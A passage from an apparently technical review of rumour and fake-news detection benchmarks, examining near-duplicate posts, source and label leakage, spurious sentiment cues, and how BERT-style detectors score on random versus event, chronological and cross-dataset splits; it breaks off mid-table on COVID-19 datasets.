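d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of a and the first j characters of b. The cost c is 0 if the i-th character of a equals the j-th character of b, and 1 otherwise. The three terms correspond to deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one.

For example, two Twitter15 posts, sent about 20 minutes apart, mourn the driver who died with Paul Walker. Their text is identical except that the earlier post has "who" where the later one has "that". Turning "who" into "that" takes two substitutions and one insertion, so the distance is 3.

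Mu and colleagues counted a test post as a near-copy if a training post was within a distance of 20, which they equate with two or three different words. They then checked which posts a fine-tuned BERT had classified correctly under a random split. The last two columns below follow from their counts:

| Dataset | Test posts | Near-copies of training posts | Correct on near-copies | Correct on the rest |
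|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 149 | 35 (23%) | 35 of 35 | 102 of 114 (89.5%) |
| Twitter16 | 83 | 26 (31%, published as 30%) | 25 of 26 | 53 of 57 (93.0%) |
| PHEME | 1,161 | 181 (16%) | 167 of 181 | 844 of 980 (86.1%) |

Training on earlier posts and testing on later ones cut the share of near-copies to 2% on Twitter15, 7% on Twitter16 and 3% on PHEME. Most copies therefore appear close together in time, as expected when people repeat a breaking story.

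The near-copies affect the scores less than one might expect from their number. Leaving them out of the random test sets lowers BERT's accuracy from 91.9% to 89.5% on Twitter15, from 94.0% to 93.0% on Twitter16 and from 87.1% to 86.1% on PHEME. The much larger loss on new events must have another main cause, probably posts that discuss the same story in different words. Removing duplicates before a random split is worthwhile, but it does not make the split a fair test.

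The fixed threshold is also crude, because any two posts of 20 characters or fewer count as near-copies, whatever their content. Mu and colleagues list two PHEME posts as a matching pair, one beginning "happening now in #ferguson" and the other "Right now in #ferguson". They give the distance as 0, but it is 9. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text would treat short and long posts more evenly, giving 0.30 for the Ferguson pair and 0.03 for the Paul Walker pair.

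### Where the posts came from

Wu and Hooi found that some of the older collections used to build Twitter15 and Twitter16 supplied posts with only one label. For instance, all the Twitter16 posts from the PHEME team's 2016 collection are labelled "true". These posts drew an average of 308 replies and reposts over 185 hours, while the averages for the other groups in Twitter16 range from 338 to 623 over 567 to 1,215 hours. A model can learn to identify a post's source from these spreading patterns and so predict its label. Because PHEME and Twitter16 share posts, Twitter16 also may not be a fully independent test for a model trained on PHEME.

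Wu and Hooi measured this leak with a random forest that used only the number of interactions and the time they covered. No event in the test set appeared in the training set, and there were four classes:

| Input | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interactions | 43.0% | 43.3% | 23.2% |
| Time range | 37.1% | 44.9% | 27.3% |
| Both | 44.2% | 55.6% | 26.9% |

On Twitter15 and Twitter16, the two numbers together were more accurate than any of the eight published detectors in the same test. On PHEME, which has a single source, they were hardly better than chance. Splitting the data by event does not remove this shortcut, because posts from one source resemble each other across events. The shortcut is mainly a problem for detectors that use replies and reposts, since a model that reads only the source post has no access to either number.

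The account may also reveal which collection a post came from. Most accounts in Twitter15 posted under only one of the four labels. Wu and Hooi treat this as useful information about an account's style and credibility, and built a detector that adds features from each account's other posts. On unseen events, it was 19.0 points more accurate than the best earlier detector on Twitter15 and 20.6 points on Twitter16, but only 2.9 points on PHEME. Style may explain part of the gain. But if accounts partly revealed the collection, we would also expect a large gain on the two merged datasets and a small one on PHEME, which is not merged.

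### Labels that are wrong

None of these checks can show whether the labels are right, so someone has to read the posts alongside the fact-checks. For example, the mislabelled news photograph that Wu and Hooi found in Twitter15 was a genuine Reuters picture connected with Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014. The tweet was labelled using the verdict on a claim that Snopes had rated "false" for using a fabricated image.

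The Steve Jobs tweets in Twitter16 may have a similar problem. Mu and colleagues quote the text: "steve jobs was adopted. his biological father was abdulfattah jandali, a syrian muslim". Jobs was adopted, and his biological father was a Syrian-born man of that name, so the tweet seems broadly right. The label may come from a fact-check of a bolder version of the claim. If so, a model scores better on a random split by reproducing the error, because copies of the same tweet are in both the training and test sets.

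Thibault and colleagues recommend reading at least 25 random posts that the detector got right and 25 that it got wrong. This is a good habit, but a small sample can only find common errors. Even if 50 posts drawn at random from a whole dataset all had correct labels, the true rate of wrong labels could still be almost 6%.

### Sentiment, style and topic

Cues can also be spread over the whole text. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested four such cues: sentiment, style (how subjective the writing is), topic, and perplexity (how hard the text is for a language model to predict). They trained a classifier for each cue, for example to mark posts as positive or negative, and then chose posts so that the link between cue and label reversed between training and testing. If most false posts in training were negative and most true ones positive, the test set had the opposite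 pairing. As a control, they trained the same detector on a random sample of equal size.

The detector used DeBERTa, a later encoder in the BERT family, with frozen weights and a small network on top:

| Cue | PHEME: control → reversed | Twitter15: control → reversed | Twitter16: control → reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.7% → 31.0% | 85.0% → 35.0% | 75.0% → 25.0% |
| Style | 85.4% → 70.7% | 90.6% → 62.5% | 88.2% → 41.2% |
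| Topic | 79.7% → 64.1% | 73.9% → 47.8% | 78.9% → 52.6% |
| Perplexity | 82.5% → 42.1% | 80.8% → 30.8% | 64.7% → 41.2% |

An accuracy of 31% on a two-way choice is worse than guessing, because the detector had learned to rely on sentiment and kept doing so when that gave the wrong answer. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 17 to 64 posts, so the smaller drops are uncertain. For example, the fall on PHEME from 85.4% to 70.7% would be a difference of six posts out of 41. The drops for sentiment, however, are too large to be chance.

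These results show what a detector will learn if a dataset links sentiment to the label. They do not show that PHEME has such a link, and Wan and colleagues found that all four cues are distributed similarly among its real and fake posts. The reversed split mainly tests the detector.

In another experiment, they had Llama 3, a generative language model, rewrite posts in a particular way, and again reversed the pairing between training and testing. BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets was 78.1% on the original texts. It fell to 9.1% when the rewriting changed the sentiment, 8.8% when it switched the tone between formal and informal, and 7.0% when it changed the vocabulary difficulty. DeBERTa trained on posts with altered sentiment also improved on ordinary sentiment tests, by up to 26.7%, which is fairly direct evidence that it had learned to detect sentiment.

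Accuracy hardly changed for two generative models that classified posts from instructions alone, without training on the data. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that such models pick up deeper meaning, but a simpler explanation is that a model can't learn a false link from training data it never saw. The two models were also only 53.9% and 58.8% accurate on the original texts.

The remedy that Wan and colleagues propose also relies on rewriting. Before training, and again before classifying a new post, a generative model turns each text into a paraphrase, a summary of its factual content, or a version that is neutral on the cue in question. This is how the best of the three versions affected BERT:

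| What the rewriting had changed | BERT without the remedy | BERT with the best version |
|---|---|---|
| General wording | 17.3% | 44.1% (summary) |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 40.0% (summary) |
| Tone | 8.8% | 58.6% (paraphrase) |
| Vocabulary | 7.0% | 63.4% (paraphrase) |
| Imitated age of the author | 73.4% | 71.8% (neutral) |
| Imitated gender of the author | 74.3% | 71.5% (paraphrase) |

Wan and colleagues report improvements of up to 838%, but the largest is one detector's rise from 6.8% to 63.9%. Even with the remedy, BERT never regained the 78.1% it had on the original texts. Using two versions together helped further on a dataset of vaccine tweets. For example, when sentiment was altered, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 44.8% with neutral rewriting alone to 69.2% with a summary added.

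The last two rows of the table show how much the remedy itself lowers BERT's score. Llama 3 could barely imitate an author's age or gender, so there was little shortcut to remove, yet BERT still lost between 1.6 and 3.8 points depending on the version. That loss is small enough to accept if a dataset has a problem with tone or sentiment. But the remedy is unlikely to help with the worst problems in Twitter15 and Twitter16, because any faithful summary of a tweet about Paul Walker's death will still contain his name.

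### What a clean result leaves open

Each check covers one kind of leak, and Thibault and colleagues warn that a dataset can pass theirs and still contain other shortcuts. A poor result shows that a clue to the label exists, but not that a given detector uses it.

| Check | What a poor result reveals | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The classes come from different periods | Stories that mark the label within one period |
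| Frequent words | Common names or terms predict the label | Rarer words, phrases and combinations of words |
| Edit distance | The test set repeats training posts | The same claim in other words |
| Source features | The label depends on which collection a post came from | Sources that differ in ways nobody measured |
| Reading a sample | Wrong labels and unclear posts | Errors in a few per cent of posts |
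| Reversed pairing | The detector will learn a given cue | Cues that nobody thought to reverse |

Thibault and colleagues also asked whether anyone could judge the posts. They give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator it refers to. Eight human experts rated about 42 examples from each of 29 datasets. A dataset passed if the experts could assess at least 75% of its examples with a web search. PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16 all failed.

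Posts with too little information to check make high text-only scores more suspicious for verification, because a model that gives the right verdict on such a post must be guessing or using some other clue. These posts matter less for rumour detection, because a post can be too vague to check and still be recognisable as an unconfirmed claim, or make no claim at all, like "Right now in #ferguson" with a link.

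## Testing on new events, later posts and other datasets

Researchers measure how much a detector relies on leaks in the data by training the same model twice, once on a random split and once on a split that keeps a whole story, a later period or another dataset out of training. In every comparison on tweets described below, the stricter split gave the lower score. The smallest drops, of 9 to 14 points, were in separating rumours from non-rumours in PHEME. Models that predicted whether a rumour was true often did no better than guessing.

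### How to build each test

Leave-one-event-out testing suits PHEME because every post belongs to one of a few news events. With the five large events, researchers train five models, each on four events, and test each one on every post about the event it was not trained on.

The overall score then depends on how the results for the separate events are combined. If a verifier gets all 14 Essien rumours right but only 261 of the 522 rumours about the Sydney siege, averaging the two events' accuracies gives 75%, while pooling all the rumours gives 51%.

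Twitter15 and Twitter16 have hundreds of small events, so Wu and Hooi use an event-separated split instead. They assign each event entirely to the training, validation or test set, so all 80 posts about Paul Walker's death are in the same set. They use 10% of the data for validation and divide the rest 3 to 1 between training and testing.

Researchers disagree about whether these two datasets allow such a split. Wu and Hooi say the event IDs of all three datasets are publicly available. Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*, state that Twitter15 and Twitter16 come without an event split. Mu and colleagues, in *Examining the Limitations*, also ruled out holding out one rumour at a time, because they found no grouping of posts by event in any of their datasets. Different copies of the data may contain different files.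 Wu and Hooi counted 298 and 182 events, so they almost certainly had some grouping, and their public code is the obvious place to look for it.

A chronological split needs only the date of each post, which the tweet ID contains. In *It's about Time*, Mu and colleagues train on the earliest 70% of posts, validate on the next 10% and test on the latest 20%. This imitates real use, but the test posts can still concern events in the training set. The large PHEME events began in the order Ferguson, Ottawa, Sydney, Charlie Hebdo and Germanwings. If they did not overlap, the latest 1,161 posts would be all 469 about Germanwings and 692 about Charlie Hebdo, and another 807 posts about Charlie Hebdo would be in the training set. About 60% of the test posts would then concern an event that is also in the training set.

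The plain chronological split can also change the mix of labels. In the true-or-false version of Twitter15, the training set has 285 true and 234 false posts, but the test set has 52 true and 96 false. In Twitter16, where the two classes do not overlap in time, the latest 20% of posts would all have the same label.

Mu and colleagues therefore also use a stratified chronological split. They sort the true and the false posts separately, cut each list at 70% and 80%, and merge the pieces. This keeps the balance of labels, but when the classes come from different periods, a test post can be closer in time to training posts of the opposite class than to those of its own. Suppose all the true posts date from 2014 and all the false ones from 2015. A true test post from December 2014 is then closer to the false training posts from January 2015 than to the latest true ones, from September. If the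 model has linked names in the news to labels, those names will lead it to the wrong label.

Training on one dataset and testing on another is the easiest test to set up, but only if both datasets define their labels the same way and share no posts. When Wu and Hooi trained on Twitter15 and tested on Twitter16, they replaced the training posts about events found in both datasets with posts about other events.

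### BERT and a word count on later posts

Mu and colleagues compared BERT-base and BERTweet with a baseline that had no pre-training. The baseline is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each of 5,000 words and short phrases and adds up the weights of those in the post. These are the macro F1 scores, averaged over five runs:

| Data and split | Word counts | BERT | BERTweet |
|---|---|---|---|
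| PHEME, random | 80.9 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| PHEME, plain chronological | 63.9 | 73.7 | 71.6 |
| PHEME, stratified chronological | 63.5 | 75.7 | 71.0 |
| PHEME, one event left out | 63.2 | 70.7 | 71.4 |
| Twitter15, random | 85.0 | 87.9 | 90.4 |
| Twitter15, plain chronological | 56.4 | 52.9 | 57.4 |
| Twitter15, stratified chronological | 41.4 | 52.8 | 55.2 |
| Twitter16, random | 89.3 | 91.5 | 89.3 |
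| Twitter16, stratified chronological | 48.7 | 47.2 | 45.1 |

Guessing at random scores about 50% on all of these tasks, and giving the same answer every time scores at most about 40%.

On PHEME, BERT lost 9 to 14 points but stayed well above guessing. Its lead over the word counts grew from 3.9 points on the random split to between 7.5 and 12.2 on the stricter splits. The word counts can only use words that appeared in training, while pre-training gives BERT some information about the meaning of new words. A random split therefore makes pre-training look less useful for rumour detection than it is.

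BERT scored slightly lower with one event left out than on either chronological split. This would fit a chronological test set with many posts about Charlie Hebdo, but the difference is small compared with the spread of nearly five points.

On Twitter15, BERT classified 85 of the 148 later posts correctly, or 57.4%. Always answering "false" would have been correct for 96 of them. Most of the training posts were true, so nobody could have known this beforehand, but the result shows how little of what BERT had learned still applied. On Twitter16, it classified 48 of 82 posts correctly, with a 95% interval of 48% to 69%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

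Mu and colleagues write that BERT and BERTweet significantly outperform the word-count model on every benchmark under chronological splits. Their results support this on PHEME, but on Twitter15 the word-count model beat BERT by 3.5 points under the plain split. On Twitter16 it scored higher than both encoders, though by much less than the variation between runs.

They also tested posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, where BERT's score fell only from 91.2 to 87.5. The small drop is less reassuring than it looks because the non-rumours in that dataset come from mainstream media and the rumours from a service that debunks them. A model can therefore separate the two by style, whatever the date. A chronological split removes clues that change with the news, but not lasting differences between sources.

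Mu and colleagues suggest that time matters more in small datasets, since performance fell much more on Twitter15 and Twitter16 than on PHEME and Weibo. But the task may matter more than the size, because their models classify whether a claim is true on Twitter15 and Twitter16, and whether a post is a rumour on PHEME. Results for the truth labels in PHEME help distinguish the two explanations.

### Judging truth on an unseen event

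Pelrine and colleagues trained models to label rumours true, false or unverified using four of the large PHEME events, and tested them on the 458 rumours about Charlie Hebdo. The training events contain 1,514 rumours, about three times as many posts as the training set for true and false posts in Twitter15. These are some of the macro F1 scores:

| Model | Random split | Charlie Hebdo held out |
|---|---|---|
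| RoBERTa-large | 87.7 | 29.0 |
| BERT-base | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| BERTweet | 81.8 | 29.0 |
| BERT-Tiny | 67.3 | 36.5 |
| Best earlier system | 66.7 | 51.3 |

Guessing at random among the three labels would give about 33%. Of the nine language models, only BERT-Tiny did better, and the other eight scored between 24.2% and 30.3%. The large falls are not limited to the smallest datasets. Verification with BERT-base lost 57 points on PHEME, where rumour detection lost 9 to 14.

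The smallest model scored highest, but each model had only one run on this split, so their ranking means little. RoBERTa-large's 20-point lead over BERT-Tiny on the random split did not carry over to a new event.

The earlier system, VRoC, scored 51.3. Pelrine and colleagues attribute this to such systems using information beyond the content of the post. However, they also describe VRoC as a network that takes text as input and learns four tasks at once: detecting rumours, tracking them, classifying stance and judging truth. Its advantage may therefore come from the extra labels used in training. A single held-out event is also weak evidence for a general advantage.

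Wu and Hooi ran a similar test with all four labels and 20 runs per model. They used classes of nearly equal size, so guessing is right about 25% of the time. The table gives accuracy on events that were not in the training set, with the standard deviation over the runs:

| Model | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME, 973 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.0 ± 4.8 | 37.9 ± 6.7 | 40.9 ± 3.2 |
| RoBERTa | 35.3 ± 5.7 | 34.8 ± 6.7 | 42.3 ± 4.5 |
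| DistilBERT | 38.1 ± 4.5 | 38.0 ± 4.2 | 43.3 ± 3.6 |

These scores are only slightly above chance. The differences between the encoders are mostly no larger than the variation between runs of one encoder, so this test gives no reason to use a larger one. A small network that uses only word counts from the source post reached 42.8% on PHEME, about the same as the encoders, but scored lower than all three on Twitter15.

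Wu and Hooi also tested four detectors that use replies or reposts, and another language model, XLNet. On Twitter15, the eight models scored 74.0–89.2% when events were mixed and 30.5–42.8% when they were separated. On PHEME, they scored 58.3–69.2% with mixed events and 37.3–43.4% with separated events. Wu and Hooi attribute the smaller fall on PHEME to its labels, which journalists gave to individual posts. This can only be part of the explanation, because the journalists judged truth story by story. PHEME scores were also lower when events were mixed, so they had less room to fall.

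Khoo and colleagues provide one of the cleanest comparisons, because they changed only the split. Their model, a transformer that reads the replies, had an F-score of 77.4 on PHEME with a random split and 37.5 points lower with a split by event. They wanted to know whether the data or the split explained why the model did much worse on PHEME than on Twitter15 and Twitter16. The random split removed most of the difference.

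### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Ni, Li and Kao (2021), in *True or False*, fine-tuned BERT-base on each of five datasets in turn and tested every model on all five. GossipCop and PolitiFact contain headlines checked by two fact-checking websites. The bold scores are for training and testing on the same dataset:

| Trained on | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
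|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | **89.6** | 60.6 | 38.5 | 50.3 | 43.4 |
| Twitter16 | 47.7 | **91.1** | 40.5 | 24.2 | 28.9 |
| PHEME | 45.7 | 25.8 | **84.3** | 50.9 | 56.3 |
| GossipCop | 43.4 | 47.1 | 44.3 | **81.6** | 57.9 |
| PolitiFact | 37.3 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 37.5 | **86.4** |

The scores appear to be macro F1. The model trained on Twitter15 scored 60.6 on Twitter16, and every other score on a dataset the model was not trained on was 58 or lower. Claims that occur in both Twitter15 and Twitter16 may partly explain the 60.6, since Ni and colleagues do not describe removing them.

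The PHEME row and column have a more basic problem. The researchers count PHEME's 3,830 non-rumours as "true" posts and its 1,972 rumours as "false", but only 393 of the rumours turned out to be false. Kochkina and colleagues point out this mix-up in their 2023 study. The error makes transfer between PHEME and the other datasets look worse than it should, because the labels mean different things in training and testing.

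The mix-up probably also explains the score of 25.8 for training on PHEME and testing on Twitter16, which is below the 33 that always giving the same answer would get. Twitter16 contains posts from the PHEME team's collection, all labelled "true". If the same posts are rumours in PHEME, the model learned to call them "false". The other scores, such as those between the Twitter datasets and the headline collections, are poor even without this problem.

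Ni and colleagues then wrote simple statements in pairs, such as "Human blood is generally blue" and "Human blood is generally red". They kept 200 that people found easy to judge. All five models classified 48 to 52% of them correctly. The model trained on Twitter16 labelled almost everything false, and the ones trained on PHEME and GossipCop labelled almost everything true.

This led Ni and colleagues to propose a paired test, which counts an answer as correct only if the model gets both statements of a pair right. If a model answers five of eight statements correctly but gets both right in only one of the four pairs, its accuracy falls from 62.5% to 25%. A model that gives the same answer to everything scores 50% on the ordinary test and zero on the paired one. For the paired test, somebody has to write the opposite of every post by hand.

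They also reversed the meaning of test posts containing certain names and changed the labels to match. Altering the posts with "Obama" and "Paul" lowered BERT's accuracy on Twitter15 from 89.7% to 73.1%, which is 37 more mistakes on about 223 posts. Judging by how common the names are in the dataset, about 37 test posts should contain one of them, so the model probably got nearly every altered post wrong. It seems to have learned which label went with each name and ignored what the post claimed.

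### Moving to claims about the pandemic

Kochkina and colleagues (2023) kept the labels consistent and tested five detectors, including BERT on the source post alone. With PHEME's four labels and one event left out at a time, BERT was 62.8% accurate, compared with 62.6% for always answering "non-rumour". On random folds of Twitter15, it was 86.7% accurate. When BERT was trained on PHEME and tested on Twitter15, its accuracy was 37.7%. When it was trained on Twitter15 and tested on PHEME, its accuracy was 15.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

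The low figure of 15.2% probably has to do with non-rumours, which make up 63% of PHEME but a quarter of Twitter15. In Twitter15 they come from different periods than the rumours, so a model may learn to recognise them by topics that do not occur in PHEME. A model that never predicted "non-rumour" on PHEME and guessed among the other three labels would be right about 12.5% of the time.

To test models on later posts, Kochkina and colleagues built COVID-RV, a set of 775 Twitter conversations from 2020. They started from 62 false claims about COVID-19 and searched for tweets about them with more than 100 retweets. Annotators marked whether each tweet agreed with the claim, and a conversation was labelled "false" if its first tweet agreed and "true" if it disagreed. Since every claim was false, the test measures whether a model can tell endorsing a false claim from debunking it. Twitter15 and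 Twitter16 use the same labelling rule, but PHEME does not.

The scores on COVID-RV were extremely low. BERT's accuracy was 0.5% after training on the four PHEME labels and 8.8% after training on Twitter15. Much of this is due to the set-up, which let the models predict "unverified" or "non-rumour" even though no conversation in COVID-RV has those labels. Kochkina and colleagues kept the extra labels to imitate someone applying a ready-made model to new data.

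The macro F1 scores need the same caution. After training on Twitter15, CT-SAVED, a detector pre-trained on unlabelled pandemic tweets, had an F1 of 34% for true conversations and 52% for false ones. Its published macro F1 is only 21.5% because the average includes zeros for the two labels absent from the test data. Averaged over the two labels that do occur, it would be 43%, which beats always answering "true" (28.5%) or always answering "false" (about 38%). The statement that all the models scored below the majority baseline therefore understates some of them. BERT's macro F1 over the same two labels is only 12%.

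Kochkina and colleagues then added one or three labelled conversations per claim to the training data. BERT's accuracy rose from 3% to 58% with one and 60% with three, still slightly below the roughly 62% it would get by always answering "false". With three examples per claim, it identified 98% of the false conversations but only 16% of the true ones, so it had mainly learned which answer was more common. The extra examples also came from the same claims as the test, so these results don't show how the model would handle an unknown story.

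The study also measured how different the training and test vocabularies were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of word i in the test data and qᵢ is its share in the training data. A word that makes up 1% of the test text but 0.01% of the training text adds 0.01 × log₂ 100, or 0.066, to the divergence. Across 13 pairs of datasets, the correlation between this divergence and average accuracy was −0.76. Some of this correlation may arise because pairs within one dataset also share a labelling scheme and a mix of labels, while pairs across datasets often do not.

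Comparing splits of the same dataset avoids part of that problem. In *Examining the Limitations*, Mu and colleagues measured vocabulary overlap by dividing the number of words found in both the training and test sets by the number found in either. On Twitter15, overlap fell from 19.6% with a random split to 11.2% with a chronological one, while BERT's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 36.6%. Across several datasets and splits, overlap and accuracy had a correlation of 0.865. New vocabulary therefore seems to explain a good part of the fall in accuracy, but the words always change along with the story, so no experiment on rumours can fully separate the two effects.

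### Which figures can be compared

On the tweet datasets, BERT scores between 24 and 76 on the stricter tests, excluding those that train on one dataset and test on another. Most of that range comes from differences in the number of labels, because guessing scores about 50% with two labels, 33% with three and 25% with four.

It helps to ask how much of the lead over guessing survives the stricter split:

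share kept = (strict score − guessing) / (random-split score − guessing)

Here is the calculation for BERT. The last row uses accuracy and the others use macro F1.

| Test | Labels | Test posts | Guessing | Random split | Stricter split | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME, later posts | Rumour, non-rumour | 1,161 | 50 | 84.8 | 73.7 | 68% |
| PHEME, each event left out in turn | Rumour, non-rumour | 5,802 | 50 | 84.8 | 70.7 | 59% |
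| PHEME, Charlie Hebdo held out | True, false, unverified | 458 | 33 | 81.2 | 24.2 | None |
| Twitter15, later posts | True, false | 148 | 50 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 8% |
| Twitter16, later posts | True, false | 82 | 50 | 91.5 | 47.2 | None |
| Twitter15, later posts | All four | 298 | 25 | 61.5 | 36.6 | 32% |

On new events, BERT keeps most of its lead in detecting rumours but almost none in predicting whether they are true. This makes sense if phrases that mark unconfirmed news, such as "reports of", carry over from one event to the next, while false claims have no comparable markers.

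The four-way version of Twitter15 lies in between, probably because it mixes both tasks. Wu and Hooi's figures for Twitter15 roughly agree with this row. The largest lead among their eight models on separated events is only 36% of the smallest lead on mixed events, so no model kept more than 36% of its lead.

Wu and Hooi's 41% for BERT on PHEME is not directly comparable with Pelrine and colleagues' 24%, because only the former includes non-rumours and balanced classes. The Twitter16 test set has 82 posts, so the difference between 47% and 53% is about five tweets, and the scores show only that BERT was near chance.

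The random-split scores also differ between studies. On four-way Twitter15, *Examining the Limitations* reports an accuracy of 61.5% for BERT, while Pelrine and colleagues report a macro F1 of 77.5%. The classes are so balanced that the choice of metric can hardly explain a 16-point gap, so the training set-up must matter a lot. A sensible comparison therefore uses two splits from the same study, with the same model and labels.

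### Whether replies solve the problem

The obvious reply is that the post alone contains too little information, and that a model should also use what other people did with it. Bi-GCN, short for bi-directional graph convolutional network, is the best-known attempt. It treats the source post and the replies as points in a network and links each reply to the post it answers. In each layer, every post's vector takes in the vectors of the posts linked to it:

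H⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(Â H⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾)

H contains one vector per post, Â is a scaled table of who replied to whom, W holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Bi-GCN runs this twice, once with the links pointing from the source post down to the replies and once with them reversed. It then averages the vectors in each direction, joins the two averages and feeds them to a softmax layer.

In *Examining the Limitations*, Mu and colleagues gave Bi-GCN the same test as BERT, using all four labels. "Backward" means training on the newest posts and testing on the oldest:

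| Model and input | Dataset | Random | Forward in time | Backward in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, source post | Twitter15 | 61.5% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Bi-GCN, post and replies | Twitter15 | 83.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% |
| BERT, source post | Twitter16 | 59.8% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Bi-GCN, post and replies | Twitter16 | 85.4% | 48.9% | 51.7% |

Bi-GCN still beat BERT on later posts, by 4.9 points on Twitter15 and 10.9 on Twitter16, so the replies do help. But its lead on the random split was much larger, at 22 to 26 points. On Twitter15, Bi-GCN also kept only 28% of its advantage over random guessing, slightly less than BERT kept of its own.

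Mu and colleagues also removed the source post from the input. On Weibo, a transformer that read only the comments had an accuracy of 92.9% on a random split and 93.8% on later posts. They found many words such as "false", "really?" and "truth" in the comments on false rumours. A model trained on comments can therefore work on new stories, but partly because some comments already contain the answer, and those comments don't exist yet in the first minutes after a post.

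Wei, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Propagation Uncertainty*, extended Bi-GCN so that the model can adjust the strength of the links between posts, since a reply may have nothing to do with the claim. On PHEME, with three truth labels and one event left out at a time, they report 69.0% accuracy for their model and 49.2% for Bi-GCN. Always answering "true" would be right for 44.4% of all the rumours.

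Two details weaken this result, which seems to contradict the poor results on unseen events. The researchers chose their settings by testing on the Charlie Hebdo event, which is also one of the nine test events. They also seem to have averaged over events, so that the 14 Essien rumours count as much as the 522 from Sydney. Averaging would explain why Bi-GCN's weighted F1 of 63.2% is far above its accuracy of 49.2%, a gap that is hard to explain if all the posts are pooled. In an event where every rumour has the same label, an accuracy of 49.2% gives an F1 of 66%. Several small PHEME events are almost like that, and a model that happens to favour the right label on them gains a lot.

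### Publisher style as a possible new shortcut

Wu and Hooi's own remedy, publisher style aggregation, uses all the posts in the dataset by the account that wrote the source post, instead of the replies. It turns the words of these posts into vectors and adds or averages them. Three sets of filters then scan the result for patterns of three, four and five words to produce a "style" vector, which the model adds to the source post's vector before choosing a label. The idea comes from human fact-checkers, who often look at an account's other posts.

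Its gain on unseen events was about 20 points on Twitter15 and Twitter16 but only 2.9 on PHEME, which raised the suspicion that accounts partly reveal which collection a post came from. But the model did well when Wu and Hooi trained it on one Twitter dataset and tested it on the other, scoring 64.0% on Twitter16 and 60.8% on Twitter15, compared with 40.7% and 41.7% for DistilBERT.

Twitter15 and Twitter16 both took news events from verified media accounts, so a model that recognises a news organisation by its style can label that organisation's posts "non-rumour" in either dataset. Transfer between the two datasets is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model learned something general about how reliable accounts write.

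In *Examining the Limitations*, Mu and colleagues trained a classifier on account details alone, such as the number of followers and whether the account was verified. On the later posts of Twitter15, its F1 was 0.635 for non-rumours but only 0.039 for false rumours. This suggests that account details helped it identify non-rumours, which researchers had collected from media accounts, but were almost no help in identifying false rumours.

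So a good part of the gain probably comes from a new shortcut, recognising accounts. Knowing that a post comes from an established newsroom is useful in practice, but it does not help when a newsroom repeats a false report or an unknown witness is right. Wu and Hooi separated events but not accounts, so the same account can appear in both training and testing. Separating accounts as well would show how much of the gain depends on recognising them.

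### Stricter tests in 2025 and 2026

Stricter splits have become more common since then, but they are not standard. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (2025) still uses random five-fold splits for the Twitter datasets and leaves out one event at a time for PHEME. Some of the difference between a model's scores on the two kinds of data therefore comes from how the data was split.

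*Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) tests on new events, on the latest 300 posts, and across datasets, moving from Twitter to Reddit and from PHEME to the Twitter datasets. For the new events, the researchers train on Charlie Hebdo, Sydney and Germanwings, and test on Ferguson, Prince and Essien. This split matters a lot if the labels are true, false and unverified, because true rumours make up 55% of the rumours in the training events but only 2% in the test events. A model that learned the training proportions would fail even if it represented the posts well. Researchers who hold out a few events should publish the label proportions for both the training and test events.

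*Lifelong Evolution* (2025) gives a detector the five large PHEME events in date order, much as a real system would encounter them. However, it labels all rumours "fake", including the 329 of 470 Ottawa shooting rumours that journalists found to be true. Its "Twitter16" is also a different collection of 12,475 posts about events such as Hurricane Sandy, so its scores don't measure performance on the 818-post dataset of the same name.

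Other recent studies test on events absent from the training data. *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) trains on PHEME and Twitter data from before the pandemic and tests on COVID-19 tweets. Its system, which pairs a large language model with a small trained agent, was more accurate on those tweets than earlier detectors designed for early detection. *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks Using Domain-Gated Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) holds out all 449 posts about one murder case from a Persian dataset, on the grounds that most methods do much worse on new events.

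None of these studies repeats the 2022 and 2023 experiments on the same splits, but accuracy still falls when detectors are tested on a different dataset. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) trained detectors that combine text and images on each of three newer benchmarks and tested them on the other two. Their accuracy was 6.5 to 36.9 points lower than that of detectors trained on the target benchmark.

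## The COVID-19 fake-news datasets

Encoders correctly classify about 82% of the items in one well-known dataset of COVID-19 fake news, which contains news articles, and 98 to 99% in another, which contains mostly tweets and similar short posts. The gap more likely comes from how the researchers collected the true and false items than from short posts being easier to check.

### Several datasets with one name

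Koirala's *COVID-19 Fake News Dataset* (2021) contains 3,119 news items from December 2019 to July 2020. Koirala gathered them with Webhose.io, a web-crawling service, and labelled them by hand as true, false or partially false. The published version merges the false and partially false items, so an article with one wrong claim among many correct ones can have the same label as an invented story.

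*Fighting an Infodemic: COVID-19 Fake News Dataset* (Patwa, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) presents 10,700 English posts and articles. The "real" items are tweets from 14 official or verified accounts, such as those of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Indian Council of Medical Research. Someone read each tweet and marked it as real if it had useful information about the pandemic. The "fake" items are false claims that the team collected from social media and from fact-checking websites such as PolitiFact and Boomlive.

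| | Koirala | Patwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
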